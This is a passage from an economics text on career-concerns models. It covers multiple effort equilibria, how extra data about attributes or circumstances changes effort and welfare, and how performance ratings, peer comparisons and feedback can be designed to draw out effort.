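The worker doesn't know whether she is able, and her reward is the probability employers assign to her being able. If employers expect her to work, they expect success with probability 0.7. After a success they put the probability that she is able at 0.45/0.7, or 0.64, and after a failure at 0.05/0.3, or 0.17. Her reward is therefore 0.48 higher after a success than after a failure. Working raises her chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, so it raises her expected reward by 0.4 × 0.48, or about 0.19.

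If employers expect a worker to shirk, they learn nothing about her ability from whether she succeeds, because both kinds of worker succeed equally often without effort. Their forecast stays at 0.5 either way, so she gains nothing by working.

Suppose the cost of effort is 0.1. If employers expect her to work, she gains 0.19 by working, which exceeds the cost, so she works. If they expect her to shirk, she would gain nothing by working, so she shirks. Both expectations come true, so the model has two equilibria, and nothing in the worker's talent or tastes determines which one occurs. Two firms could hire the same people for the same work and see quite different amounts of effort. In a third equilibrium, employers expect her to work with a probability of about 0.62, which makes her indifferent between working and shirking. This equilibrium is fragile, because she would work for certain if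 employers became slightly more optimistic and shirk if they became slightly more pessimistic.

If her first-period wage is fixed, the worker is better off by 0.1 in the equilibrium without effort. Whoever benefits from successful projects is worse off, because projects succeed 30 per cent of the time instead of 70. This gives an employer a reason to look for a bonus that rules out the no-effort equilibrium, as *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* goes on to do.

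Effort can also hide differences in ability. Suppose that without effort an able worker succeeds with probability 0.7 and any other worker with probability 0.3, while effort raises both probabilities to 0.9 at a cost of 0.1 to the worker. Success is then informative only if employers think the worker may have shirked. If they expect her to shirk, working gains her 0.16, which exceeds the cost, so she works. If they expect her to work, working gains her nothing, so she shirks. Since neither expectation would be correct, the only equilibrium is for her to work with a probability of about 0.46, at which the gain from working equals its cost.

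Dewatripont and colleagues were the first to notice that career concerns could have several equilibria. They restrict their first paper to changes around a given equilibrium and refer readers to its companion, *The economics of career concerns, part II*, for the case in which effort and talent reinforce each other. A simple version multiplies the two, so that Y = aθ + ε. With normal distributions the forecast is again a straight line, and its slope is

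a*σ_θ² / (a*²σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

One more unit of effort raises the expected outcome by μ, the agent's average ability, so its marginal value is μ times this slope. That value now depends on the conjecture a*. If μ is 2 and both variances are 1, the marginal value is 0 when employers expect no effort, 1 when they expect an effort of 1, and 0.8 when they expect an effort of 2. It rises at first because more expected effort makes the outcome more informative about ability. It then falls because employers who expect a lot of effort attribute more of the outcome to it, so a given increase in the outcome raises their estimate of ability by less.

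With an effort cost of a²/2, there are two equilibria, at efforts of 0 and 1. The equilibrium at 0 is easier to escape than the one in the project example. If employers expected an effort of 0.1, the agent would supply 0.2. If they then expected 0.2 of the next agent, she would supply nearly 0.4, and after a few more rounds effort would be close to 1. In the project example, employers who expected the worker to work with a probability of 0.1 would see the worker shirk, and their expectations would fall back to zero. How much a bad equilibrium matters therefore depends on whether slightly higher expectations are enough to escape it, and we can't tell this from the equilibrium conditions alone.

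A model in which ability and effort reinforce each other can still have a unique equilibrium. In *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017), effort raises the chance that a skilled agent will achieve a single breakthrough, so ability and effort are complements. The equilibrium is unique because the agent works over time, and more effort at one moment reduces the incentive to work at others.

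## Does the agent work harder when the principal has more data?

So far the principal has known only the outcome and roughly what such agents are like. Real employers, lenders and insurers usually know more. A bank may know how well a cardholder understands money, and that her employer furloughed her in March. Whether such knowledge makes her more careful depends on what it describes. Liang and Madsen distinguish attributes, which help predict an agent's type (such as a worker's creativity), from circumstances, which help predict the noise (such as an illness or injury). Data on attributes tend to reduce effort, while data on circumstances tend to increase it.

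### One extra signal

The normal model with both variances equal to 1 shows why. When the principal sees only the outcome, the slope of the forecast is 1/2. If effort a costs a²/2, the agent's effort is also 1/2. Liang sets two variations on this model as an exercise.

In one of them, employers also see a test score, S = θ + δ, where the error δ is independent of everything else and has a variance of 1. The score alone reduces the variance of their belief about her ability from 1 to (1 × 1)/(1 + 1), or 1/2. They then interpret her outcome as before, but with 1/2 as the variance of ability:

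slope = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

Their forecast is (μ + S + Y − a*)/3, the average of three equally reliable pieces of evidence: the prior mean, the test score and the outcome minus expected effort. The worker can influence only the outcome, so her effort falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

In the other variation, employers learn something about her luck, such as whether she had help or a bad week. The signal is now S = ε + δ, again with an error variance of 1. It leaves them just as uncertain about her ability but reduces the variance of the noise to 1/2:

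slope = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

Employers now subtract S/2, their estimate of her luck, as well as her expected effort. What remains is a more reliable guide to ability, so they give it more weight, and her effort rises to 2/3.

Adding either signal to the outcome improves the forecast equally, reducing the variance of the employers' belief about her ability from 1/2 to 1/3. But one signal raises effort and the other lowers it. If employers have both signals, the variance falls to 1/4 and effort returns to 1/2, because the signals halve their uncertainty about both ability and luck. A more accurate forecast can therefore raise effort, lower it or leave it unchanged.

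Dewatripont and colleagues had already found this pattern without assuming normal distributions, for a single agent who works before the extra signal arrives. Under their rule, an extra signal strengthens the incentive if, for a given outcome, a higher value has the same implication for ability and effort, whether good or bad, and weakens it if the implications conflict. A higher test score is good news about ability but a sign of less effort, since ability now accounts for more of the result, so observing test scores weakens the incentive. Evidence of good luck is bad news about both ability and effort, because luck now accounts for more of the result, so observing luck strengthens the incentive. The rule requires log-concave noise and a signal whose higher values are consistently good or consistently bad news about whatever it describes.

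### What colleagues' results reveal

Data about other people can have the same effects. Suppose several agents do similar work and employers see everyone's outcome. The agents may share part of their type, perhaps because they trained at the same school, or part of their noise, perhaps because they all sold in the same weak market.

If the variances of ability and noise are still 1, and half of the variance in ability comes from a part that all the agents share, then a colleague's outcome has a variance of 2, of which the shared part contributes 0.5. Observing that outcome reduces the variance of the shared part to 0.5 − 0.5²/2 = 0.375. Adding the 0.5 that is specific to the agent gives a variance of 0.875 in her ability, so the slope is 0.875/1.875 = 0.47. If the agents share half of their noise instead, the same calculation leaves a variance of 0.875 in the noise, and the slope is 1/1.875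 = 0.53.

| Number of agents | Slope with shared ability | Slope with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Infinitely many | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With infinitely many colleagues, employers know the shared part exactly, but they can't learn the part personal to the agent from anyone else's results. Effort therefore stays above zero when agents share ability, and stays below the efficient level of 1 when they share noise.

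In 1997, Meyer and Vickers established the result for two agents and normal distributions. Yildirim summarises it as follows: comparison with peers strengthens incentives when peers' output mainly reflects common noise, and weakens them when it mainly reflects common talent. Liang and Madsen, in the 2020 version of their paper, proved that effort falls steadily with group size when agents share part of their type and rises steadily when they share part of the noise. Their proof covers groups of any size and a broad class of log-concave distributions.

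The forecast of the agent's ability also depends directly on her colleague's result. In the two-agent example with shared ability, that result has a weight of +0.13, so the agent gains a little whenever her colleague does well. Yildirim calls the resulting loss of incentive reputational free-riding. An employer who publishes everyone's results would therefore want coworkers with different skills, although withholding some of the results can work better. With shared noise, the weight is −0.13, and a colleague's success counts against the agent because it is a sign that conditions were easy.

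Most colleagues share some luck and some ability. With two agents and normal distributions, letting employers see a colleague's result raises an agent's effort if the two agents' luck is more closely correlated than their ability, and lowers it if their ability is more closely correlated. If the two correlations are equal, employers ignore the colleague's result, because a good one suggests both a talented group and easy conditions, and the effects on their estimate of the agent's ability cancel out. To predict the effect of publishing a league table, an employer therefore needs to know whether luck or ability is more closely correlated, as well as how closely the results move together.

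### The average effect on a population

Liang and Madsen (2024) study what happens when a market starts to measure a new characteristic across a whole population. Everyone sees the data before choosing how hard to work, so people who differ in that characteristic may respond differently.

In the 2021 version of Liang and Madsen's paper, for example, a borrower's attributes include her financial literacy, the size of her social network and her political affiliation. Her circumstances include a wedding, a lawsuit settlement and a spell of unpaid leave. In practice, the lending startup Lenddo considered how many friends or followers a borrower had online, and the credit-scoring company ZestFinance considered how often a borrower moved house.

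By their first theorem, measuring an attribute lowers average effort or leaves it unchanged, while measuring a circumstance raises it or leaves it unchanged. The theorem assumes log-concave distributions and a condition called affiliation, which means roughly that a high value of the measured part never makes high values of the unmeasured part less likely. Financial literacy would satisfy affiliation if borrowers who understand money better tended to be at least as reliable in other ways.

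When the noise is normal, the result for attributes has a short proof that does not assume affiliation. The slope of the forecast is then proportional to the variance of ability that remains after the principal sees the outcome, as in the example with two types of worker. More data about ability may leave the principal less certain about some people, but it cannot increase the remaining variance on average, so the average slope cannot rise.

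The theorem treats the measured characteristics as fixed. This is a substantial assumption, because a borrower who knows that a lender counts her followers can acquire more. Liang and Madsen answer that each characteristic may matter only a little, and that people may not know how the algorithm uses it. This answer is more convincing for a score built from hundreds of variables than for one where people know which variable matters most.

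People often do not know what data a lender holds. The theorem still holds in that case, because the borrower's effort depends on what she believes the lender knows. She has less reason to budget carefully if she becomes convinced that the lender has learned more about her character, whatever else it knows, and more reason if she becomes convinced that it knows about her unpaid leave.

### Who changes their effort

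An average can hide large differences between people, but the second theorem gives a condition, called strong homoskedasticity, under which there are none. The measured characteristic may shift the centre of the principal's remaining uncertainty, but it must not change the spread or shape. In Liang and Madsen's example, a market measures people's postcodes but not their incomes. Average income may differ between postcodes, but the condition fails if incomes are more unequal in some postcodes than in others.

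When the condition holds, measuring an attribute lowers effort equally for everyone, and measuring a circumstance raises it equally for everyone. Suppose a bank learns how financially literate its borrowers are, and borrowers at every level of literacy vary equally around the average for that level. More literate borrowers start with a better forecast, but a missed payment changes the bank's opinion of every borrower by the same amount, so they all have the same reason to avoid one. Normal distributions always satisfy the condition, which is why the test score above reduced effort to 1/3 whether the score was high or low.

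When the condition fails, a new measurement makes the market more certain about some people but may make it less certain about others. Liang and Madsen illustrate this with a labour market in which residential stability has a small direct effect on productivity and reliability has a large one. Reliability lies between 0.9 and 1 for the 95 per cent of workers with the most stable addresses, but can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 for the remaining 5 per cent, who move very often.

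If employers see neither attribute, the marginal value of effort is about 0.16 for everyone. Once they measure residential stability, it falls to about 0.077 for stable workers, whose reliability employers now know fairly precisely. It rises to about 0.82 for frequent movers, who might be unreliable or excellent, so employers rely heavily on their output to find out which. Average effort falls by more than a quarter, as the first theorem predicts, but the frequent movers, who are one worker in twenty, work five times as hard as before. If first-period pay is fixed, the new data make them worse off and everyone else better off. Liang and Madsen add that the workers who are worse off may belong disproportionately to a disadvantaged group, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

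Circumstance data can also redistribute uncertainty. The forecast for the salesman whose luck is wild one year in ten has an average slope of about 0.41. Suppose he and his employers learn in advance which kind of year it will be. In an ordinary year the slope rises to 0.5, and in a wild year it falls to 0.01 because his results reveal almost nothing about him. The average rises to 0.45, but in the wild years he barely works. Liang and Madsen's assumptions exclude heavy-tailed luck like his, though the average still moves in the direction their theorem predicts.

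These results about average effort also depend on a quadratic cost, which makes effort proportional to its marginal value. If marginal cost instead rises at an increasing rate, a rise in incentive adds less effort than an equal fall removes, so average effort drops when the data affect people's incentives unequally. This reinforces the result for attributes, but it can overturn the result for circumstances if the data raise some people's incentives and lower others'.

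### Whether to allow the data

People who care a lot about their reputation may already be working too hard, so more effort is not always better. The third theorem concerns welfare, which Liang and Madsen again measure as output minus the cost of effort. The table applies this measure to the test score and the evidence of luck from the start of this discussion. Each entry is the net gain from effort, with effort in brackets.

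| Weight on reputation (β) | Outcome alone | With test score | With evidence of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 (0.5) | 0.278 (0.33) | 0.444 (0.67) |
| 2/3 | 0.5 (1) | 0.444 (0.67) | 0.444 (1.33) |
| 0.75 | 0.375 (1.5) | 0.5 (1) | 0 (2) |

The test score raises welfare only if β is above about 0.71, where people would otherwise work too hard and a weaker incentive brings effort closer to the efficient level. The evidence of luck raises welfare only if β is below about 0.63. Between these values effort is already close to efficient, and either kind of data reduces welfare.

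The theorem shows more generally that an attribute that lowers the average marginal value of effort improves welfare only when β is above some threshold, and that a circumstance that raises it improves welfare only when β is below some threshold. A regulator who thinks borrowers take too little care should therefore be wary of attribute data and more open to circumstance data, and one who thinks they take too much should do the reverse. If effort only improves the measured result, circumstance data reduce welfare at every β.

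For some attributes no value of β is high enough, because the cost of effort rises with its square and unequal effort is therefore expensive. If MV is the marginal value of effort before the measurement and MV₊ a given person's marginal value afterwards, the attribute can improve welfare at some β only if

average of MV₊² < MV²

Residential stability fails this test. The average square rises from 0.026 before the measurement to about 0.039 after it. Suppose β is about 0.93, so that everyone initially supplies twice the efficient effort and the net gain is zero. Measuring stability brings 95 per cent of workers almost exactly to the efficient level, but it raises the frequent movers' effort to about ten times that level. The average net gain falls to about −1.6 per person.

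In the 2021 version, Liang and Madsen conclude that a regulator should discourage data that sort some people into well-understood groups and leave the rest in a poorly understood mixed group. This advice is based only on incentives, since their measure of welfare excludes any benefit from more accurate forecasts, which might help a bank avoid bad loans or an employer put people in suitable jobs. A regulator would have to weigh those benefits separately.

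### When ability and luck are related

The basic model assumes that ability and noise are independent, but able people often work in different conditions from everyone else. Let X again be the outcome without effort, θ + ε, and let c be the covariance of ability and noise. When both are normal, the forecast is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of ability with X, divided by the variance of X:

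slope = Cov(θ, θ + ε) / Var(θ + ε) = (σ_θ² + c) / (σ_θ² + σ_ε² + 2c)

If c is zero, this is the usual formula. The slope is greater than 1 if c is below −σ_ε², and negative if c is below −σ_θ². A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so a slope above 1 requires ability to vary more than luck, and a negative slope requires luck to vary more than ability. If the two variances are equal, the slope is 1/2 whatever the covariance, unless ability and luck cancel out exactly and every outcome is the same.

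For example, suppose a hospital gives its hardest cases to its best-trained surgeons, and other hospitals can see a surgeon's results but not her training or her cases. Let training have a variance of 1. Each unit of it adds 2 to her skill, but the harder cases that come with it take 1 off her results. Other influences add a variance of 1 to skill and 1/2 to luck. The variance of skill is then 5, the variance of luck is 1.5 and their covariance is −2, which gives

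slope = (5 − 2) / (5 + 1.5 − 4) = 1.2

A surgeon with one more unit of skill gets results only 0.6 better on average, because she also gets patients who are harder to treat. Other hospitals therefore take a small difference in results as evidence of a larger difference in skill. If the disutility of effort a is a²/2 and she gives it the same weight as her reputation, she works harder than is efficient.

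Now suppose training adds only 1 to skill, while the harder cases take 2 off results, and other influences add a variance of 1/2 to skill and 1 to luck. The slope becomes (1.5 − 2)/(1.5 + 5 − 4), or −0.2. Better surgeons now tend to have worse results, so a better result lowers the forecast. A surgeon who dislikes even a little effort will make none, and she would gain from making her results slightly worse if doing so had no other downside for her.

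If other hospitals learn how much training each surgeon has, they can allow for its effects on both skill and results. The remaining uncertain influences are independent, so the slope falls from 1.2 to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, in the first hospital and rises from −0.2 to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1), or 0.33, in the other. Effort therefore falls in the first hospital and returns in the other.

Training here is partly an attribute and partly a circumstance, and Liang and Madsen give a rule for such cases. Suppose each unit of a characteristic adds b to type and d to noise, with b and d both positive, and let σ_z² and σ_w² be the variances of type and noise that remain once the market knows the characteristic. Measuring the characteristic lowers effort when b/σ_z² is greater than d/σ_w² and raises it when b/σ_z² is smaller. For example, a wealthy family may teach a borrower to manage money and also send her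 a cheque when she runs short. If the remaining variances are equal, a bank that learns of the family's wealth weakens her incentive to budget when the lessons affect her repayments more than the cheques do, and strengthens it when the cheques affect them more.

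## Which performance ratings draw out the most effort?

So far the principal's information has come from outside the model, but in practice somebody often decides what employers see. A university can report exact marks, letter grades or only a pass, and a hospital can publish its surgeons' results or combine them into a single score. Economists call any such summary a rating and ask which one makes the agent work hardest. They usually assume that the designer announces the rating rule before the agent chooses her effort and does not change the rule afterwards.

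Employers also know the rule, so if a university gives everyone top marks, employers learn nothing from the marks and pay everyone the average. Under any rule, their forecasts average μ in equilibrium, so the designer can only change how the forecast varies with the outcome.

### One agent and one outcome

The covariance formula still applies, but the forecast now depends on the rating. Call this forecast w, and let m be the forecast employers would make if they saw the exact outcome. When ability is normal, m equals μ + σ_θ² × score, so the score is (m − μ)/σ_θ². Employers who see only the rating can do no better than average m over all the outcomes that would have earned that rating. The covariance of such an average with m equals the average's own variance, so

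marginal value of effort = Cov(w, m) / σ_θ² = Var(w) / σ_θ²

Dewatripont and colleagues derive this result for any distribution of noise. Averaging can only remove variation, so Var(w) is largest when employers see the exact outcome. Full disclosure therefore draws out the most effort, and a coarser rating weakens the incentive in proportion to the variance it removes from the forecast.

If both variances are 1 and effort costs a²/2, full disclosure produces an effort of 0.5. If employers instead learn only whether the outcome was above its expected value, μ + a*, half of all agents pass. Employers forecast μ + 0.564 after a pass and μ − 0.564 after a fail, so the variance of the forecast is 0.564², and effort falls to about 0.32. The agent's incentives give the same answer, because extra effort raises her chance of passing by 0.282 per unit and a pass is worth 1.128 more to her than a fail,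 which makes the marginal return to effort 0.282 × 1.128, or about 0.32.

| What employers see | Effort |
|---|---|
| Exact outcome | 0.50 |
| Five grades | 0.46 |
| Three grades | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail, mark at the expected outcome | 0.32 |
| Pass or fail, mark one standard deviation higher | 0.22 |
| Nothing | 0 |

In the rows for three and five grades, the boundaries are set where they draw out the most effort. Five grades then reduce effort by only 8 per cent, so a university with other reasons to use letter grades loses little effort by using them. A very hard exam draws out less effort than one that half the candidates pass, because most candidates are too far from the pass mark for a little more work to change their result.

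Statisticians call a rating a garbling of the outcome if it depends only on the outcome, perhaps with random noise added. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that garbling weakens the incentive if a higher outcome is always better news about ability and always a sign of more effort. Both conditions hold when ability and the noise in the outcome have log-concave distributions.

When the second condition fails, hiding the exact outcome can increase effort. In the earlier example of a worker who either has a skill or lacks it, effort was only 0.27 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 and employers saw her exact result. If employers instead see only a pass or fail, with the mark set at the average result of an unskilled worker, nearly all skilled workers and half of the unskilled ones pass. Employers then put the chance that she has the skill at about two thirds after a pass and close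 to zero after a fail. Effort raises her chance of passing by 0.80 per unit, so its marginal value is 0.80 × 2/3, and her effort doubles to 0.53. Effort rises because an unskilled worker who just passes looks the same to employers as most skilled ones.

In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, effort adds either 0 or 1, and her grade is the sum of the two. Under full disclosure, effort helps her only if her talent is 0, when it makes her look like a 1, so she expects to gain at most 1/3. Under pass/fail grading, employers see only whether her grade is at least 1. If they expect her to work, everyone passes and they forecast 2, the average talent. A student who shirks fails if her talent is 0, so she loses 2/3 on average. If effort costs between 1/3 and 2/3, she therefore works under pass/fail and shirks when employers see the grade.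 Employers learn nothing from the pass/fail result because everyone passes, but students still work because they would risk failing if they shirked.

Rodina (2020), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, examines when more precise information strengthens the incentive, without assuming that effort and ability add together. A key factor is how effort changes what the outcome reveals about ability. Effort has no such effect in the additive model, but in the earlier project example, success revealed ability only if employers thought the worker had tried. Rodina also finds that the usual claims can fail under more sophisticated ways of revealing information, which earlier papers had implicitly excluded.

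In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) credit an earlier version of Rodina's paper with showing that full disclosure maximises effort for a wide range of technologies. They point out that the agent in that paper works to build her reputation only once. Over a longer career, what employers learn early on leaves them less uncertain about her ability, which weakens her later incentives.

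### Combining old and new results

Full disclosure can also reduce effort when the rater has several measurements. Hörner and Lambert start with a rater who has one noisy measure of effort alone and another of ability alone. Suppose ability and both noise terms have a variance of 1. If the rater publishes both measures, employers ignore the first because it contains no information about ability, so the agent makes no effort. If the rater publishes only their sum, the situation is the same as in the basic model with a noise variance of 2, and effort is 1/3. Putting a weight of 0.59 on the effort measure and 0.41 on the ability measure raises effort slightly, to 0.35. To motivate effort, the rating has to depend on effort, or the agent can't influence it, and on ability, or employers won't care about it. Employers must also be unable to separate the two measures.

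Results from different years can play these two roles. Suppose a worker's career lasts three years. Her ability stays constant and has a variance of 4, each year's noise has a variance of 1, and she values pay next year half as much as pay this year. She makes no effort in the last year. Before the second year, employers see her first result. Before the third, they see a rating that combines her first two results, but they can no longer look up the first result itself.

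The rating that best predicts ability weights the two results equally. It leads to the same effort as full disclosure, 0.51 in the first year and 0.22 in the second. The rating that maximises total effort multiplies the second result by 1.12 and subtracts 0.12 times the first. Effort falls to 0.38 in the first year but rises to 0.43 in the second, so the total rises from 0.73 to 0.80.

The subtraction works because the worker cares little in her first year about pay two years away, so the first result in the third-year rating is mostly a measure of ability. Subtracting part of that result removes some of the ability from the rating and gives second-year effort a larger share. Employers adjust for this, but they are so uncertain about her ability that their forecast still rises by 0.76 for each unit of the rating. If the variance of ability were below 3, the best weight on the first result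 would be positive.

A good first year thus raises her pay in the second year and lowers it slightly in the third. Hörner and Lambert call this benchmarking. They connect it with Murphy (2001), which found that firms commonly judge managers against the previous year's performance. This practice can increase managers' total effort, even though it rewards them for holding back in a single year.

### The best rating over a long career

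Hörner and Lambert solve the general problem in continuous time, where the formulas are simpler. The agent works forever, and her ability drifts at random while tending back towards its average. One unit of time is how long it takes for the correlation between her current and later ability to fall to about 0.37. Output at each moment is effort plus ability plus noise. The rater sees all past output, but employers see only the current rating and pay her what they expect her to produce, given that rating.

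They first prove that no rating beats a linear one, which is a weighted sum of past outputs. Any other rating can be split into the weighted sum of past outputs that best approximates it and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every past output. With normal distributions, the remainder is also uncorrelated with ability and with the score for effort at any date, so it only makes the rating less precise. If the rater removes it, employers respond more strongly to what is left. Random noise reduces effort for the same reason, though a rater who thought people were working too hard could add some deliberately.

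It remains to choose the weight u(t) on output of age t. If the rating has a variance of 1 and r is the agent's discount rate, then

marginal value of effort = [∫ u(t) e^(−rt) dt] × Cov(rating, ability)

The integral measures how much the agent values the effect of effort on her future ratings. The covariance measures how much employers care about the rating. To maximise the covariance alone, the rater would report the best estimate of ability, which gives output of age t a weight proportional to e^(−κt). Here κ is larger when ability varies more and noise less. The integral calls for weights that suit the agent's patience. The best compromise is

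u(t) = d × e^(−rt) + e^(−κt), where d = √r × (1 − √r) / (κ − √r)

as long as r and κ differ. Each of the two terms gives a running total of past output that fades at a constant rate. Such a total is a Markov process, meaning that its present value is all one needs to know about the past to predict its future. Their sum is not Markov, because the same rating can consist of different amounts of the two totals, which fade at different speeds. Researchers have long known that credit ratings are not Markov either, and Hörner and Lambert note that a mixture of two Markov processes describes them better. They consider their model more suitable for teachers and surgeons, whose raters are more plausibly benevolent and able to commit to a rule.

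If r is below 1, d is positive and past results fade more slowly from the ratings than from the best estimate of ability. At r = 1, full disclosure draws out the most effort. Benchmarking occurs when √r lies between 1 and κ. For example, if r = 3 and κ = 4, then d is about −0.56, and a good result raises the agent's ratings for the first 0.58 units of time and lowers them afterwards. The marginal value of effort is 0.46, compared with 0.43 under full disclosure.

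The gain depends on employers forgetting old ratings. If they can look them up and the rater observes only output, full disclosure is best. In the three-year example, employers who remembered the first result could add it back and work out the second.

### Rewarding or penalising a colleague's success

When several people do similar work, the designer can also use colleagues' results. Yildirim studies agents with related talents, each with an employer who sees only that agent's rating. Like the test score in the earlier example, a colleague's success raises the estimate of the agent's talent but makes her own good result weaker evidence of effort. Under full disclosure, the forecast is higher exactly when the score is lower, which reduces the covariance between the two. The employer gets more effort by leaving out the colleague's result.

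Usually the employer can do better still. With normal distributions, Yildirim finds that the best confidential rating leads to the forecast

w = ½ × (m + k × score)

where m is now the forecast from everyone's results, measured from its average, and k makes the two terms in the brackets equally variable. The formula rewards effort as directly as possible while leaving the rating informative enough about talent for employers to pay attention.

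Whether this rating rewards or penalises a colleague's success follows from a little algebra. If the agents' noise is independent, the forecast m equals the agent's own result minus σ_ε² times the score. The colleague's result therefore enters w only through the score, which it lowers, multiplied by ½ × (k − σ_ε²). The value of k satisfies

k² = σ_ε⁴ + (σ_θ² − σ_ε²) / Var(score)

If noise varies more than ability, k is less than σ_ε² and the rating rewards the colleague's success, but if ability varies more, the rating penalises it. The table gives each agent's effort when the two agents' abilities have a correlation of 0.9 and the disutility of effort a is a²/2.

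| Variance of ability, of noise | Employers see both results | Own result only | Best confidential rating | Its weight on the colleague's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| 1, 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.28 |

In the first row, an agent's own result is such a weak indicator of her ability that employers would hardly respond to it, and her colleague's result makes the rating more credible. In the last row, her own result reveals a lot about her ability. Subtracting part of her colleague's result removes some of that ability from the rating, so effort makes up a larger share of it, much as it did when the previous year's result was subtracted.

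The more luck colleagues share, the more the best rating shifts towards penalising a worker for colleagues' success. With the variances in the first row, it penalises that success once the correlation of luck exceeds about 0.34, whereas under full disclosure employers would do so only above 0.9, the correlation of talent. If a worker's effort also helps colleagues, the rating shifts the other way, because their success is then partly evidence of that effort.

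The choice of rating also affects whom an employer should hire. With the variances in the last row, raising the correlation of talent from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts effort from 0.76 to 0.58 if employers see everyone's results. Under the best confidential rating, the same change raises effort from 0.82 to 0.89. An employer should therefore look for people with similar talents if it rates them confidentially, and people with different talents if it publishes results.

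These exact results depend on normal distributions. For other distributions, Yildirim shows that a rating built from the same formula draws out at least as much effort as full disclosure, and calculates an upper limit on the effort any rating could produce. In one non-normal example, this rating raises effort by at least 25 per cent over full disclosure and comes within 3.6 per cent of the upper limit.

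### Confidential and public ratings

If the employer in the last row of the table published both agents' ratings, other employers could work out both results. This would amount to full disclosure, and effort would fall from 0.89 to 0.58. Yildirim proves that the best public ratings never draw more effort from any agent than the best confidential ones. When ratings are public, each agent's forecast has to be correct given everyone's ratings, but when they are confidential, it only has to be correct given her own.

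Yildirim concludes that principals prefer confidential ratings and agents prefer public ones. Average second-period wages are the same either way, so agents gain from working less under public ratings. In the example, making ratings public lowers each agent's cost of effort from 0.39 to 0.17. The agents' preference depends on a fixed first-period wage. If employers competed for the agents and paid them in advance for their expected output, agents would prefer confidential ratings too. Net of her cost of effort, each would receive 0.89 − 0.39 = 0.50 under confidential ratings and only 0.41 under public ones.

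Yildirim compares the two regimes to pay secrecy and pay transparency, because a wage reveals the employer's forecast. About 60 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States report that their employer bans or discourages talk about pay, while the European Union has legislated for transparency. This pattern fits the model, but other economists explain pay secrecy by its effect on wage bargaining, and the pattern alone isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

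When all agents have the same cost of effort, the best public rating is full disclosure. Withholding information from a public rating raises total effort only if some agents respond to incentives much more than others. In one of Yildirim's examples, three agents' abilities have a correlation of 0.6, and the third agent's effort is nine times as responsive as that of the other two. Full disclosure produces a total effort of 4.62. The best public rating reports two numbers. The first is almost entirely the third agent's result, and the second is the difference between the other two agents' results. This rating raises total effort to 4.79, but the first two agents' effort falls from 0.42 to 0.15 each.

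### Telling workers how they are doing

An employer may also choose what to tell the worker. In Hörner and Lambert's model this doesn't affect her effort, because a better result raises the forecast of her ability by the same amount whatever her current standing. It does affect her effort when the reward is a promotion, since a worker close to the threshold for promotion has much more to gain from a better result than one far above or below it.

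In *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns*, Hansen studies a worker, such as a junior lawyer, who works for two periods and is promoted if the employer's final estimate of his ability is above a threshold. Only the employer sees his output. He works hard in the second period if she tells him he is close to the threshold, and relaxes if she tells him he is far above or below it. If the disutility of effort is quadratic, his average effort in the second period is the same however much she tells him, but feedback makes his effort more variable, which raises his average disutility. For example, a certain effort of 0.4 gives him a disutility of 0.08, while an equal chance of 0.2 or 0.6 gives him 0.10 on average.

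The prospect of feedback also affects his effort in the first period. If he expects to hear that he is above the threshold, a better first result will make him safer, so the employer will expect less effort from him next and attribute more of his second result to ability. This gives him an extra reason to work hard at the start. If he expects to hear that he is below the threshold, a better first result would bring him closer to it and make the employer expect more effort, so he has a reason to hold back.

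Hansen assumes that effort in the first period would otherwise be too low, and looks for the policy that gives worker and employer the largest joint surplus. Under this policy, the employer tells workers their exact results only if they fall within a band above the threshold. Workers below the band and the very best performers above it all get the same uninformative message. Telling every successful worker his exact result would produce more effort, but the loss from uneven effort would outweigh the value of the extra work. The employer has to commit to the policy in advance, because once the first result is in, she would prefer to tell every worker whatever makes him work hardest.

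### Choosing how closely to assess

Reducing noise often costs money, because someone has to write more exams or watch more work. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, an evaluator chooses an intensity of assessment, h, between 0 and 1. Ability has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 1/h − 1, so the slope of the forecast is h. The evaluator therefore strengthens incentives directly by paying for more intense assessment, and she chooses a higher h the more productive she thinks effort is.

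The model then adds a stereotype, a fixed and mistaken belief that society holds about a person's average ability. Society still learns from results how productive her effort is. Suppose each unit of effort actually adds one unit of output, effort a costs the person a²/2, and an assessment of intensity h costs the evaluator h². If society judged the person's ability correctly, the evaluator would choose an intensity of 0.5 and the person's effort would be 0.5.

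Suppose society underestimates her average ability by 0.12. Her results are better than expected, so society concludes that her effort is unusually productive. In the steady state, the evaluator raises the intensity to 0.6 and her effort rises to 0.6, though society believes it is 0.66. Her results fit these beliefs exactly, so society has no reason to change them. If employers pay only for ability, she earns 0.12 too little on average while working a fifth harder than she otherwise would.

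A person whom society overestimates by 0.12 can settle at an assessment intensity and an effort of only 0.3. With larger overestimates, effort can keep falling instead of settling. His disappointing results make effort look unproductive, so the evaluator assesses him less, he works less, and his results get worse. More intensive assessment reduces the mistake about effort's productivity in both cases, so the paper recommends making assessment cheaper. The model assumes that society never corrects its mistake about ability, however much evidence accumulates. If society could correct it, it would escape both outcomes.

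### When the agent knows his own quality

In the normal model, more precise measurement strengthens the incentive to work, and any harm comes from people working too hard. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, find a different harm when the agent knows his own quality, as in Spence's model. An applicant chooses how much effort to put into something with no value in itself, such as cramming for a test, and this effort is less of a burden for better applicants. The principal sees a noisy test result and decides whether to approve the applicant. Without a test, she would reject everyone.

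In the equilibrium where the principal approves some applicants, making an already precise test more precise can leave her worse off. Nearly everyone who prepares already passes and nearly everyone else fails, so she gains little from removing the remaining luck. But greater certainty of passing persuades some additional unqualified applicants to prepare, and she approves them.

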